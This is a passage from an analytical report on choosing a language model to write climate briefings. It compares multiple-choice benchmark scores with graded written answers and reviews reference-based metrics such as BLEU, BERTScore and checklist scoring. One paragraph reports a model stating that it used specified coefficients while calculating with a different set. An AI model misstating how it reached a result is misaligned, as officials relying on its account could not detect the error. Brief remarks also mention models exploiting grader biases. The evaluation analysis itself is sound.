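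The rest of the gap comes mostly from the options. The responses show that on many problems a model computed a badly wrong value, found that it was not on the list, and chose the nearest option. This sometimes works on AtmosSci-Bench because of how the wrong options are set. Where they are multiples of the right answer, say 200, 300 and 400 for a right answer of 100, any result below 150 leads to the correct letter, but a program that returned 130 would fail even at the 20% tolerance. Picking the nearest option can also fail, as it did on the entropy question with the bare "0", where a Gemma model calculated 2.88 and picked 3.2. A smaller part of the gap comes from problems with several parts, where one letter earns full credit but a program must get every quantity right.

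Reading the program also reveals errors in method that a multiple-choice answer would hide. One problem about a pollution plume specifies a "totally overcast night" and names the set of published coefficients to use. GPT-5.5, with extended reasoning, wrote that it was using those coefficients but calculated with a different set. DeepSeek-V4-pro treated the night air as stable, although thick cloud keeps the ground from cooling and makes the air neutral. In a briefing, GPT-5.5's error would misstate where a number came from, and an official would have no way of noticing.

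### Leaked, unanswerable and worn-out questions

Balepur and colleagues find four faults in multiple-choice sets: clues in the options, leakage, unanswerable items and saturation.

Leakage means that test questions were in a model's training data, so its score may reflect memory. Many benchmark items appear on live web pages, often as flashcards or study guides. In the *BenchMarker* audit, ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU items that the researchers' tool found online and 75% on the rest. The gap may reflect memorisation, but in eight of the 12 sets the models did slightly worse on the items found online. Leakage is therefore a good reason to distrust a score, but it is hard to estimate how far to adjust the score for it.

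An item is unanswerable if its key is wrong, if two options are right or if the wording leaves out something essential. The AtmosSci-Bench templates that were judged faulty are probably of this kind. Ordinary bad writing also distorts scores. The ten models averaged 75% on items that broke at least two of 19 writing rules and 83% on the others. Removing the badly written items moved some models by up to two places in the ranking. These figures are approximate because a language model decided which items broke the rules, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators (a kappa of about 0.5).

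As models improve, a successful test becomes saturated, meaning the best models all score near the top and the test can no longer separate them. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues removed the questions that their test models usually got right.

### Which repairs change the task

Most of the fixes that Balepur and colleagues propose come from educational testing. They recommend countering leakage with live tests whose questions change over time, as examination boards do when they write new papers. To reduce unanswerable questions, they recommend following educators' rules for writing questions and having people and models check them together. Paired questions like those about the sun and rain can expose models that ignore the question.

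Scoring can also discourage guessing. Under ordinary marking, a blind guess among four options gains 0.25 points on average, so a model loses nothing by guessing. In an example from their Balepur and colleagues slides, the fourth option becomes "I don't know", worth 0, and a wrong answer costs a point. A random pick now loses 0.25 on average. Alternatively, the model gives a probability for each option, and the grader adds up the squared errors. If it puts 80% on the right option and 10%, 5% and 5% on the others, its penalty is

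0.2² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.055.

A model that put 100% on a wrong option would get a penalty of 2. This fix provides evidence about one more of the seven qualities of a good briefing, because a model scores well only if its confidence is justified. It doesn't test whether the model can tell which uncertainties an official needs to hear about.

For saturation they suggest item response theory, which estimates the ability of the models and the properties of the questions together. In a common version, a model of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

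1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Test makers can keep items with high values of both. A negative a means that weaker models do better than stronger ones, which usually points to a mistake in the item. It may not catch every bad key, though. If strong models drift to the keyed option because it is the nearest, as they did in AtmosSci-Bench, a faulty item can look perfectly healthy. The other suggestion is to have people write questions that are easy for humans and hard for models, which at least makes the errors easier to interpret.

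Repairing a benchmark can introduce new faults. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, meant partly to remove clues to the answer from the options. Yet Chandak and colleagues' classifier, which saw only the options, scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original. When Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to fix the writing errors in TruthfulQA items, the share with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten items had a new error.

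After all these repairs, the model would still be choosing from a list. That is a good test of whether it can compare answers, but Balepur and colleagues estimate that at most 7.2% of the queries in one collection of ChatGPT conversations ask for an evaluation or comparison. Two of their proposals change the task. In a constructed-response question, the model answers without seeing options, as in AtmosCoder-Bench. In the other format, the model picks an option and justifies it, and a grader marks the justification too. The options can still help the model, but the justification gives some evidence of coherence.

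### Questions that have only one right answer

Many multiple-choice questions don't work once their options are deleted. Some refer to the options directly, as in "Which of the following is correct?" Others leave it unclear how specific an answer should be, or have several good answers of which the test lists only one. Chandak and colleagues therefore kept only questions that two human annotators judged specific enough and uniquely answerable. This reduced GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 198 questions to 126. In MMLU-Pro, the share of questions on law, history and psychology fell sharply. Ran and colleagues likewise removed any problem with an open-ended answer or several valid ones, and they acknowledge that many real quantitative problems in their field have such answers.

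Both groups had good reason to do so, since a disputed reference answer would have spoiled the comparison, but the question "Is the AMOC weakening?" would have failed either filter. The gap of 12 to 27 points comes from calculations with one correct result, so the climate service can't subtract it from a candidate's multiple-choice score to estimate how well the model would write a 1,500-word briefing. Many different briefings would be acceptable, which makes the writing easier, but an acceptable briefing has to get dozens of statements right, leave out nothing important and reach a conclusion that follows from them. A model could compute the RAPID trend perfectly and still not mention the dispute over the heat-flow evidence.

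## Whether a multiple-choice ranking predicts who writes better

The climate service could accept that answer options inflate scores and still defend its multiple-choice results. It only has to pick one of five models, so it needs them ranked correctly. If the options raise every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Chandak and colleagues accept in principle that a test that measures models' ability inaccurately may still identify the better of two.

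The defence can be checked by giving the same models both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, as Xu and colleagues did for Earth science when they released EarthSE.

### Eleven models on EarthSE

Xu and colleagues gave 11 models multiple-choice and free-response questions from Earth-Iron and the harder Earth-Silver. They scored the free responses by win rate, the percentage of questions on which GPT-4 chose the model's answer over the reference answer. GPT-4 compared the two answers on relevance, scientific rigour and specificity, without being told which was which.

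| Model | Earth-Iron, multiple choice (%) | Earth-Iron, win rate (%) | Earth-Silver, multiple choice (%) | Earth-Silver, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7 | 94.0 | 75.0 | 62.4 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 58.0 | 75.2 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 93.2 | 95.8 | 58.0 | 74.3 |
| Claude-3.5 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 56.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.6 | 61.9 | 56.0 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 82.0 | 55.6 | 22.0 |
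| Gemini-1.5 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 54.4 | 62.8 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 92.7 | 77.1 | 54.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.4 | 92.1 | 53.6 | 44.4 |
| Grok-3 | 93.0 | 98.7 | 53.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.4 | 13.7 | 36.0 | 4.4 |

Xu and colleagues did not correlate the two columns, so the correlations here are new calculations from their scores. On Earth-Iron, the squared differences in rank add up to 122, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 732/1,320 = 0.45. On Earth-Silver, rho is 0.04, with tied models sharing the average of their ranks.

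On Earth-Silver, Claude-3.7 ranks first on multiple choice but seventh on written answers, while Grok-3 ranks tenth on multiple choice but first on written answers. Across the 52 pairs of models that both tests separate, choosing the model with the higher multiple-choice score would pick the better writer 25 times, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

### Why the near-zero correlation is weak evidence

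Eleven models are too few to establish that two rankings are unrelated. With 11, rho has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The approximate 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 0.6 for the correlation of 0.04, and from −0.2 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.45. The true correlation could be moderate on both sets or zero on both.

The multiple-choice scores are also imprecise. Every Earth-Silver score is a multiple of 0.4 points, which fits a test of 250 items. At that size, a score near 55% has a margin of error of about six points either way. Ten of the 11 models lie within 9.2 points of each other, so the test barely separates them, and their order is unlikely to correlate strongly with any other measure. Much of the agreement between the two rankings comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that is poor at both tasks. Without it, rho falls to 0.28 on Earth-Iron and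 −0.24 on Earth-Silver.

The win rates have a different weakness, because GPT-4 both wrote the reference answers and judged the comparisons. Claude-3.5 won only 4.4% of its comparisons on Earth-Silver, no more than the small Llama model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overly general answers, and their instructions told GPT-4 to penalise generic statements. Vagueness is a fault in a briefing, but GPT-4 may have rewarded length as well as detail, since model judges tend to favour longer answers, as *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) warns. Claude-3.5's answers were about as close in meaning to the references as Gemini-2.5's on an automatic measure (0.77 and 0.75), yet Gemini-2.5 won 74.3% of its comparisons.

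Earth-Gold, the conversation set closer to a briefing, gives a quite different result. Each model replies three times, and GPT-4 ranks the replies and the reference by depth and originality. The score is the share of replies ranked above the reference. Another new calculation gives a rho of 0.67 between this score and multiple-choice accuracy on Earth-Silver, or 0.58 without Llama-3.1-8B. Claude-3.7 comes third on Earth-Gold, and Grok-3 drops to sixth.

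The two written tests, Earth-Gold and the Earth-Silver win rate, correlate with each other at only 0.56, so multiple choice is not the sole outlier among tests that otherwise agree. With so few models, I would not make much of the difference between 0.56 and 0.67. The near-zero figure is probably due in good part to the features GPT-4 rated highly in short answers. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the scores of today's candidates may be spread differently.

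### Short factual answers

The best recent evidence in defence of multiple-choice rankings comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six chatbots with web search on questions about same-day BBC reports. The answers were facts such as the city hosting a round of peace talks or the date a district was founded. The researchers asked one day's questions both with five answer options and with none, which produced 850 pairs of results. Three models from different developers graded the free answers against the correct ones and agreed unanimously on 805 of the 850.

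Accuracy fell from 86.9% with answer options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader. The six chatbots ranked in the same order with and without options under all three graders. Two random orderings of six would match about once in 720 tries, so luck is a poor explanation.

Removing the answer options lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 22 points, Grok 4's by 13 and Gemini 3 Pro's by 11. The comparison is slightly weakened because Gemini 3 Pro answered 100 of that day's questions, while the others answered 150. Unequal drops could normally change the ranking, but here the weaker chatbots lost the most, so the gaps widened. The chatbots' multiple-choice scores were also well spread to begin with, ranging from 69.0% to 95.6% in the main two-week test.

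*From Understanding to Generation* (2025) reports similar agreement after converting generation tasks into multiple choice. Model rankings from the two formats correlated with a rho of 0.90 for both mathematical word problems and trivia, and 0.70 for writing code. These figures come from a handful of models. As with the news questions, answers to these tasks are either right or wrong and can be checked by looking at a few words or a number, or by running a test.

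Even with short answers, the ranking of models can change. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond and had a model check the free-form answers against the key, several of the 17 models they tested changed rank by more than chance would explain. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. The researchers suggest that these three did well because their developers optimise them for conversation. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. The new order held when different models checked the answers.

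If that explanation is right, the ranking is most likely to be wrong about writing when the candidates come from developers with different priorities. A model tuned for multiple-choice leaderboards would then rank higher than its writing deserves, and the service couldn't detect this from the leaderboard.

The gap between two models can also disappear when the answer options are removed. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models on questions about images. On one set, Qwen2.5-VL scored about 87% with options and LLaVA-1.5 about 67%. Without options they were roughly tied, at 30% and 33% respectively.

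### Examination essays and medical cases

A finance study comes closer to testing expert writing. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on a mock version of the final Chartered Financial Analyst exam, with 60 multiple-choice questions and 43 essay questions, each based on a realistic scenario. A certified human grader marked all 989 essay answers.

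Shetty and colleagues list multiple-choice scores for 11 of the stronger models. Ten of them answered 43 to 46 of the 60 questions correctly (71.7% to 76.7%), so at most three questions separated them. Their essay scores ranged from 62.4% to 83.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one more multiple-choice question correctly than Claude Opus 4, but scored eight percentage points lower on the essays.

The rank correlation (rho) between the multiple-choice scores and the human essay grades is 0.46 for the 11 models, also newly calculated. It is almost the same (0.44) with GPT-4.1's grades in place of the human ones, so the choice of grader does not explain the result. Leaving out Palmyra-fin, the weakest model on multiple choice, lowers it to 0.26. These figures probably understate the relationship across all 23 models, because the 11 were chosen for strong performance, which narrows the range of scores.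 Models that reason at length before answering averaged 73.1% on multiple choice and 76.0% on the human-graded essays, compared with 69.4% and 62.5% for the others. The reasoning models therefore led on both, by 3.7 points on multiple choice and 13.5 points on the essays.

*Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres et al., 2025) compared up to 12 models on medical multiple-choice questions and on open-ended tasks such as summarising records and clinical note-taking. Of the open-ended tasks, only note-taking correlated positively with multiple-choice accuracy, and the correlation was weak. Summarisation correlated negatively, perhaps because the text being summarised already contains the medical knowledge that a multiple-choice test requires.

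This low correlation is weaker evidence against multiple-choice rankings than it looks, because the grading was poor. It relied mostly on automatic measures such as word overlap with a reference. The researchers also left out the models' standard conversational formatting, which they had found to improve open-ended answers. Two sets of note-writing tasks did not correlate strongly even with each other, which makes their low correlation with multiple-choice scores hard to interpret.

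*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) covers 32 difficult cases from real practice, nearly all with medical images. Physicians graded the answers. Six patient scenarios appear in both multiple-choice and free-response formats. Seven current systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, attempted each scenario in both formats, giving 42 matched pairs of verdicts. In 16 pairs, the system passed only one format, which was free response in ten pairs and multiple choice in six.

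The grading notes describe how each format can make a system look better than it is. In free response, a system can pass by mentioning every reasonable treatment, whereas in multiple choice it must choose one. But the options in multiple choice can supply an idea the system lacked. Four systems picked the right option for a patient with several leg injuries, but only two wrote an acceptable answer without the options. Of the others, one found only one of the two fractures and three failed to make a correct diagnosis.

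The format may not have caused all 16 changed verdicts. Each system answered once, and Sharma and colleagues noticed that some gave different answers to the same case on different dates, so some verdicts might have changed even if the same format had been repeated. Six of the ten passes that occurred only in free response also come from a single scenario about the neck, so the 42 pairs are not fully independent.

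Verdicts on individual answers can change without altering the ranking, because the changes can cancel out across systems. *ClinEdge* provides little evidence about ranking because its multiple-choice cases barely separated the systems: six of the seven passed two cases out of 11, and the seventh passed three. It does show that passing a multiple-choice item is poor evidence that the same system would write an acceptable answer to the same question. In one case, all seven chose the correct option, but the physicians still failed three of them for misreading the image.

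### How far apart the models are

*LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a gap between multiple-choice and open-ended rankings. It tests models on 1,080 questions about recordings lasting from ten minutes to over two hours. Each question appears both with four options and as an open question, and model judges grade the open answers against detailed rubrics. Because both forms cover the same subject matter, differences between the two rankings can't come from differences in topic.

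The comparison covers five proprietary models and seven open-source ones. Three of the open-source models were tested both with and without extended reasoning, which makes 15 entries. A new calculation gives a rho of 0.77 across all 15. Rho is 0.40 among the five proprietary models and 0.29 among the ten open-source entries.

The higher figure comes from pairs of one proprietary model and one open-source entry. Multiple choice and rubric grading agree on which ranks higher in all 50 of these pairs. Every proprietary model scored at least 62% on multiple choice, and no open-source entry reached 55%. Within the groups, the two formats agree on 7 of 10 proprietary pairs and on 25 of the 44 open-source pairs that are not tied in either format. Gemini-3-Flash ranked fourth of the five proprietary models on multiple choice and first under rubric grading.

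A high correlation in a published comparison can therefore mislead a buyer. Researchers usually test models ranging from small open ones to the best available, and that wide range produces much of the correlation. The climate service has probably shortlisted five good models already, so it needs the correlation among good models, which is slight to moderate in these studies.

Developers sometimes prune a model, deleting some of its internal connections so that it needs less computing power to run. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pruning damaged written answers more than multiple-choice answers in every setting tested. If the service wants to run a pruned model on its own computers, a multiple-choice score close to the original model's is weak evidence that the pruned model writes as well.

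### What a long text adds

Models make factual errors in long answers that they don't make when asked for each fact separately. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared models' answers to single factual questions with their answers to requests for several facts at once. Almost all the models were more accurate on the single questions. In the longer answers, accuracy fell for facts requested later in the prompt, and a run of mistakes made the next mistake more likely. Two models with equal knowledge could therefore write briefings of different accuracy if one handles many requests at once better than the other.

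Reading and writing also seem to be partly separate abilities. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested how well models write out tree-structured expressions and how well they recover such expressions from text. Rankings on standard benchmarks predicted recovery better than writing, and the difference was largest for MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The task is narrow and the comparison covers at most ten models, but the result makes sense because choosing an option mostly involves reading.

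Separate multiple-choice questions barely test qualities such as completeness and coherence. A model's knowledge limits how good its briefing can be, so differences in knowledge should distinguish strong models from very weak ones. Once all the models know enough, the differences between their briefings will depend more on what they include and how well they argue.

None of these studies correlates multiple-choice scores with specialists' grades of 1,500-word reports. The examination essays come closest, but answering a question about a supplied scenario does not require a model to find and weigh published research. I would guess from these related tasks that the correlation for full reports, among models of similar ability, would be no higher than the essay figure of about 0.3 to 0.5.

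### Using multiple choice as a screen

The service can still use its five scores to reject a candidate that is clearly out of its depth. It should know how large a difference chance could produce. For two models that each get a share p of n items right, the approximate 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

If two models each answer about 55% of 250 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is 8.7 points. At 74% on 60 questions, as in the finance examination, it is nearly 16 points. Models tend to miss the same questions, so comparing them question by question would usually give a somewhat narrower margin, but a lead of two or three questions is still too small to show which model is better.

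A gap larger than the margin is not enough reason to reject a model. On Earth-Silver, dropping every model more than 8.7 points behind the leader would remove Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Grok-3, even though Grok-3 had the highest win rate of all. The margin formula accounts for luck in the choice of questions, but not for the difference between answering multiple-choice questions and writing. I would reject only a model that falls far behind the whole group, as Llama-3.1-8B does. It scored 17 points below the next model on Earth-Silver and 31 below on Earth-Iron, and it also did badly on both written tests.

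The screen should test each system as the service will use it. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, the chatbots' accuracy on the news questions fell by 31 to 46 points. A model that scores poorly from memory may be adequate with access to documents, and the reverse can happen if its search is bad.

Scores by subject may be more useful than the total. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o performed fairly evenly across other subjects but was weak on questions about ice. That weakness would matter a great deal for briefings on ice sheets but hardly at all for briefings on air quality. Balepur and colleagues would keep multiple-choice questions for testing comprehension and checking objective facts, and use other formats for generation.

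Once the multiple-choice screen has removed the hopeless candidates, the service should compare the rest on briefings they have written. Passing the screen should not count in a model's favor at this stage. Claude-3.5 would pass comfortably, with the fourth-best multiple-choice score on Earth-Silver, but it tied for the worst win rate.

The multiple-choice scores are still worth keeping. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting them beside grades given by a model, because a system that does well only on the model-graded test may be exploiting the grader's biases. Grok-3's results on Earth-Silver fit that pattern, but they could also mean that it writes well. A subject expert would have to read a sample of its answers to find out which.

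## Scoring a report against a reference or its sources

If a specialist writes one good briefing on the Atlantic overturning, the climate service can compare every candidate's briefing with it, this year and next. Writing this reference takes most of the expert's time, and each later comparison takes little work. All versions of the method follow four steps.

1. Obtain a reference. A specialist writes one, or specialists approve an existing text.
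2. Choose the unit of comparison, which may be words, whole texts, single claims or the items on a checklist.
3. Compare the model's text with the reference, unit by unit.
4. Combine the results. Precision is the share of the model's text that agrees with the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the model's text covers. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low.

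A reference can take a long time to produce. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a proficient lawyer needs more than ten hours to summarise a complex case. The reference should also be unpublished, because a model may have memorised a published one. For this reason, *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) took its Chinese questions and reference answers from local examination papers that were not online.

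### Counting shared words

BLEU and ROUGE, two measures from the early 2000s that researchers still use widely, compare strings of words. BLEU comes from machine translation. Software finds the share of the candidate's single words that also occur in the reference (p₁), then does the same for runs of two, three and four words (p₂ to p₄). The score is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where B is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. ROUGE comes from research on summaries and puts more weight on recall. One variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

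ROUGE-L measures how many words a text shares, in order, with a reference, so it can score a contradiction above a paraphrase. If the reference is "The AMOC has weakened since 1950", the sentence "The AMOC has not weakened since 1950" contains all six reference words in order and adds one. Its recall is 1, its precision is 6/7 and its F1 is 0.92. "Atlantic overturning slowed from mid-century onwards" scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

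The same errors occur when real answers are scored. Manivannan and colleagues report five models' scores on the ClimaQA question about how distance from the Sun affects surface pressure on Mars. The reference answer gives a lower pressure for the season when Mars is farthest from the Sun.

| Model | What it answered | BLEU | BERTScore | ClimaQA's factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Carbon dioxide leaves the ice caps in warmth and raises the pressure (right) | 0.253 | 0.865 | 0.980 |
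| Llama-3-70B | More gas freezes out at greater distance (right), then a comparison with Earth | 0.262 | 0.861 | 0.896 |
| Gemma-27B | Mars has lower pressure than Earth (true, but beside the point) | 0.458 | 0.870 | 0.905 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Distance has no direct effect (wrong) | 0.388 | 0.880 | 0.175 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Distance has no significant effect (wrong) | 0.403 | 0.874 | 0.051 |

GPT-4o has the lowest BLEU score, below both wrong answers, because it explained the mechanism as a specialist would, in words the reference does not contain.

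Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE-L match human ratings better on factual questions than on open-ended ones. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had people rate long answers by seven models for correctness and informativeness, then correlated the ratings with automatic scores. On factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, the correlation between ROUGE-L and the ratings ranged from 0.44 to 0.75, depending on which model wrote the answers. On open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, it ranged from −0.14 to 0.29. A briefing on whether the AMOC is weakening is closer to an open-ended answer, since two good briefings may share few phrases. ROUGE-L scores also fell as answers grew longer, which is a problem for scoring briefings because they have to be long.

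Word matching is still somewhat useful. In a third set of questions, a good answer had to contain several short facts. Searching for those facts tracked the human ratings better than ROUGE-L did for six of the seven models. The service could also search each briefing for a few essential figures, although a search for "0.95 Sv" would miss "about 1 Sv".

### Comparing embeddings

BERTScore compares two texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to text so that similar meanings get similar lists. It gives each word an embedding that depends on its context, pairs the word with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. "Slowed" can then match "weakened", so a report can get credit for paraphrasing the reference.

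BERTScore is still poor at distinguishing a statement from its denial, because the two use nearly the same words in nearly the same context. The five BERTScores for the Mars question all lie between 0.861 and 0.880, and the two wrong answers scored highest. Long reports are also a practical problem, because RoBERTa-large, the model Fan and colleagues used to compute BERTScore in English, accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Unless the evaluator splits up a 1,500-word briefing, the score leaves out most of it.

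For EarthSE, Xu and colleagues used a simpler measure, converting each answer into a list of 384 numbers (an embedding) and comparing it with the reference's embedding. On Earth-Silver, Claude-3.5 narrowly beat Gemini-2.5 on this measure (0.77 against 0.75) despite a far lower win rate (4.4% against 74.3%). All 11 models scored between 0.72 and 0.81. A new calculation from the published scores gives a rank correlation of 0.43 between similarity and win rate, too low to be statistically significant with 11 models. Flaws in GPT-4's preferences could also contribute to the weak correlation, but a vague answer and a precise one on the same subject will often have similar embeddings, even though an official would find only the precise one useful.

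Similarity scores can also favour whichever model wrote the references. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote ClimaQA's questions and answers, and Manivannan and colleagues noticed that BLEU and BERTScore slightly favoured it. The effect was clearest when they tested five models on ClimaQA-Silver, the part of the set that no person has reviewed. GPT-3.5-turbo came first on both BLEU (0.500, with GPT-4o next at 0.465) and BERTScore, but last on factual accuracy and on the multiple-choice questions. Because a model that phrases things like the reference writer has an advantage, the service should not use one candidate's output as the reference for the others.

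Even single terms can be hard to compare. Manivannan and colleagues marked ClimaQA's fill-in items partly by exact match, but this fails "sulfur dioxide" when the reference is "SO2", so they added a measure of phrase similarity. It places each term in a short stretch of the sentence, computes the cosine similarity of the two phrases' embeddings (1 if they point the same way), and rescales it as 2 × (similarity − 0.5). "Sulfur dioxide" then gets 0.885. But when the reference was "entrainment", a cloud's drawing in of surrounding air, "mixing" got 0.726 and "evaporation" got 0.681. That gap of 0.045 is a weak reason to pass "mixing", which is a fair description of entrainment, and fail "evaporation", which is a different process.

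### Testing for contradiction

ClimaQA's factual-accuracy score addresses the problem of denials directly. It uses entailment, the relation between two statements when one follows from the other. GPT-4o-mini receives the reference as evidence and the model's answer as a claim, and must reply with SUPPORTS or REFUTES. Before choosing a word, a language model assigns each possible word a raw score. If the two raw scores are s and r,

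factual accuracy = σ(s / (s + r)),

where σ is a curve that spreads the results between 0 and 1. In the Mars example this separates the two wrong answers (0.175 and 0.051) from the rest by a wide margin, which neither BLEU nor BERTScore managed.

The name is misleading because the score measures the grader's confidence in one verdict on the whole answer, so 0.98 does not mean that 98% of the statements are true. GPT-4o-mini also has no option to reply that an answer neither supports nor refutes the evidence. Gemma's comparison of Mars with Earth contradicts nothing in the reference and gets 0.905, slightly more than Llama's answer, which did describe the mechanism. The verdicts can be wrong even on short texts. The same method classified 81% of the claims correctly in Climate-Fever, a set of real-world climate claims with evidence.

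A single verdict on a long report is almost meaningless. If 29 statements in a briefing agree with the reference and one reverses the conclusion, neither SUPPORTS nor REFUTES describes the briefing, so the grader has to judge smaller pieces of it.

### Matching a single answer

Reference-based scoring works best when there is only one answer to match. In answer matching, the grading model receives the question, a reference answer and the candidate's answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question. It does not have to determine whether either is true.

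Chandak and colleagues tested grading against a reference answer on the hardest MATH problems, where software can check exactly whether an answer is correct. When the very small Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) matched answers to the reference, its grades agreed with the software's at a Scott's pi of 0.97. DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) reached 0.98, but its agreement fell to 0.72 when it had to judge the same answers without a reference. Multiple-choice scores had an agreement of only 0.26. Showing the options one at a time, so that the model had to accept the right one and reject every wrong one, raised this only to 0.43.

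On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, where answers are in ordinary language, recent models matched answers to a reference about as consistently as two people did. Judges without a reference did worse, and the strongest of them made more than 80% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. Part of the matchers' advantage comes from how Chandak and colleagues defined success, because their human graders also compared answers with the reference and mostly lacked the expertise to judge the science themselves. The result therefore shows that models can make this comparison, but it doesn't show that the references are correct.

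Matching also adds little to the cost of an evaluation. Models wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions than to the same questions without options, often because they solved the problem, failed to find their result among the options and started again. Dropping the options saved roughly as much as the matcher cost to run. But Chandak and colleagues did not test how the matcher handles responses written to fool it, such as those that give several answers at once.

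### Why this does not carry over to reports

All these results come from questions that Chandak and colleagues selected for having a unique correct answer. They say that the method gives no guarantee where several answers are correct, and that it does not suit tasks such as summarising. Two excellent briefings on the AMOC are not equivalent in meaning, because they differ in their choice of evidence, its order and their account of its weaknesses. A matcher that required equivalence would fail either one if the other were the reference, while a matcher that accepted a loose resemblance would pass a bad briefing on the right subject.

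Fan and colleagues measured how well graders judge longer answers when they have a reference. Their set contains 7,323 pairs of answers to 1,618 questions, and most of the answers are a few hundred words long. The grader gets a reference that experts had approved and must say which answer is more accurate and complete, or call a tie. Three people with doctorates agreed with the recorded verdicts 79.9% of the time, averaged over the English and Chinese parts.

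| Grader | Agreement with the recorded verdicts |
|---|---|
| People with doctorates | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% |
| o1-mini | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| BERTScore | 53.3% |
| ROUGE | 52.6% |
| Choosing by length | 47.7% |

Having a capable model read the answers was therefore only modestly better than counting words. Fan and colleagues deliberately made the pairs hard by choosing human answers with similar marks or votes and models of similar ability, so these figures understate how well a model would separate a good briefing from a terrible one. On an older set of expert comparisons without references, GPT-4o reached 70.0%. But a service with five good candidates also has to make close comparisons.

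The models were particularly weak at recognising ties, and none in the main comparison recognised more than 9.2% of the English pairs that people had called equal. The written reasoning of two of the models shows that they most often failed to pick out the key points or to penalise irrelevant and incorrect material, problems that don't arise when the answer is one number. Better-trained graders may close some of the gap. Fan and colleagues used a better prompt and further training to raise a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 53.3% to 68.6% on the English pairs.

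### Comparing item by item

A checklist states the key points, so the grader doesn't have to find them. Ruan and colleagues use one in CLEAR, the scoring method of ExpertLongBench. ExpertLongBench has 1,050 samples from 11 professional tasks, including summarising legal cases, writing clinical notes and describing proteins.

1. Domain experts write or help refine a checklist for each type of task. The one for legal cases has 26 items, such as the cause of action, its statutory basis and the remedy sought. It took over ten hours to write.
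2. For most tasks, GPT-4o reads the expert's reference and extracts whatever it contains on each item, or "N/A" if it contains nothing.
3. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model that costs less to run, does the same for the candidate's text.
4. GPT-4o compares the two extracts for each item and decides whether the content of one includes the content of the other.
5. Software adds up the results for each text, then averages them over the task.

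If Mᵢ is the extract from the model's text for item i and Rᵢ the extract from the reference, then, for a checklist of n items,

precision = (items where Rᵢ includes Mᵢ) / n  
recall = (items where Mᵢ includes Rᵢ) / n.

Suppose one item for the AMOC briefing is the size of the long-term weakening. The reference has "about 2.3 Sv since 1950, south of 45°N", and the candidate has "about 2.3 Sv since 1950". The item counts towards precision because the reference includes everything the candidate wrote, but not towards recall, because the candidate left out the latitude. If the candidate had also given the correct figure for the period since 1993, the item would fail on precision too, because the reference doesn't include that figure.

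Scores on *ExpertLongBench* are low. The best of the 11 models in the first version, Gemini-2.0-Flash, had an average F1 of 26.8 out of 100, and the best of the 15 in the later conference version, Gemini-2.5-Pro, had 33.4. Newer models would probably do better, but some of the shortfall comes from the marking. In the task of drafting a statement of facts for a court, the references average 5,155 tokens across 41 items, or about 126 tokens per item. An extract has to include everything in the reference item to count towards recall, and no model scored above 7.9. In the task of evaluating teaching, items average about nine tokens and the best model scored 56.9. The legal task is harder in other ways too, but a capable second lawyer would also lose marks for leaving out one detail in each item. The climate service should have a second specialist write a briefing and score it in the same way,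 to find out what a good score is.

For a buyer, CLEAR's most useful result is that the models wrote something on more than 67% of the checklist items, but their F1 scores were far lower. On summaries of companies' environmental, social and governance reports, the models that covered more items even tended to score lower. Ruan and colleagues found text with the expected headings but the wrong content under them, which a grader would miss if it only checked whether a briefing mentions ocean salinity, for example.

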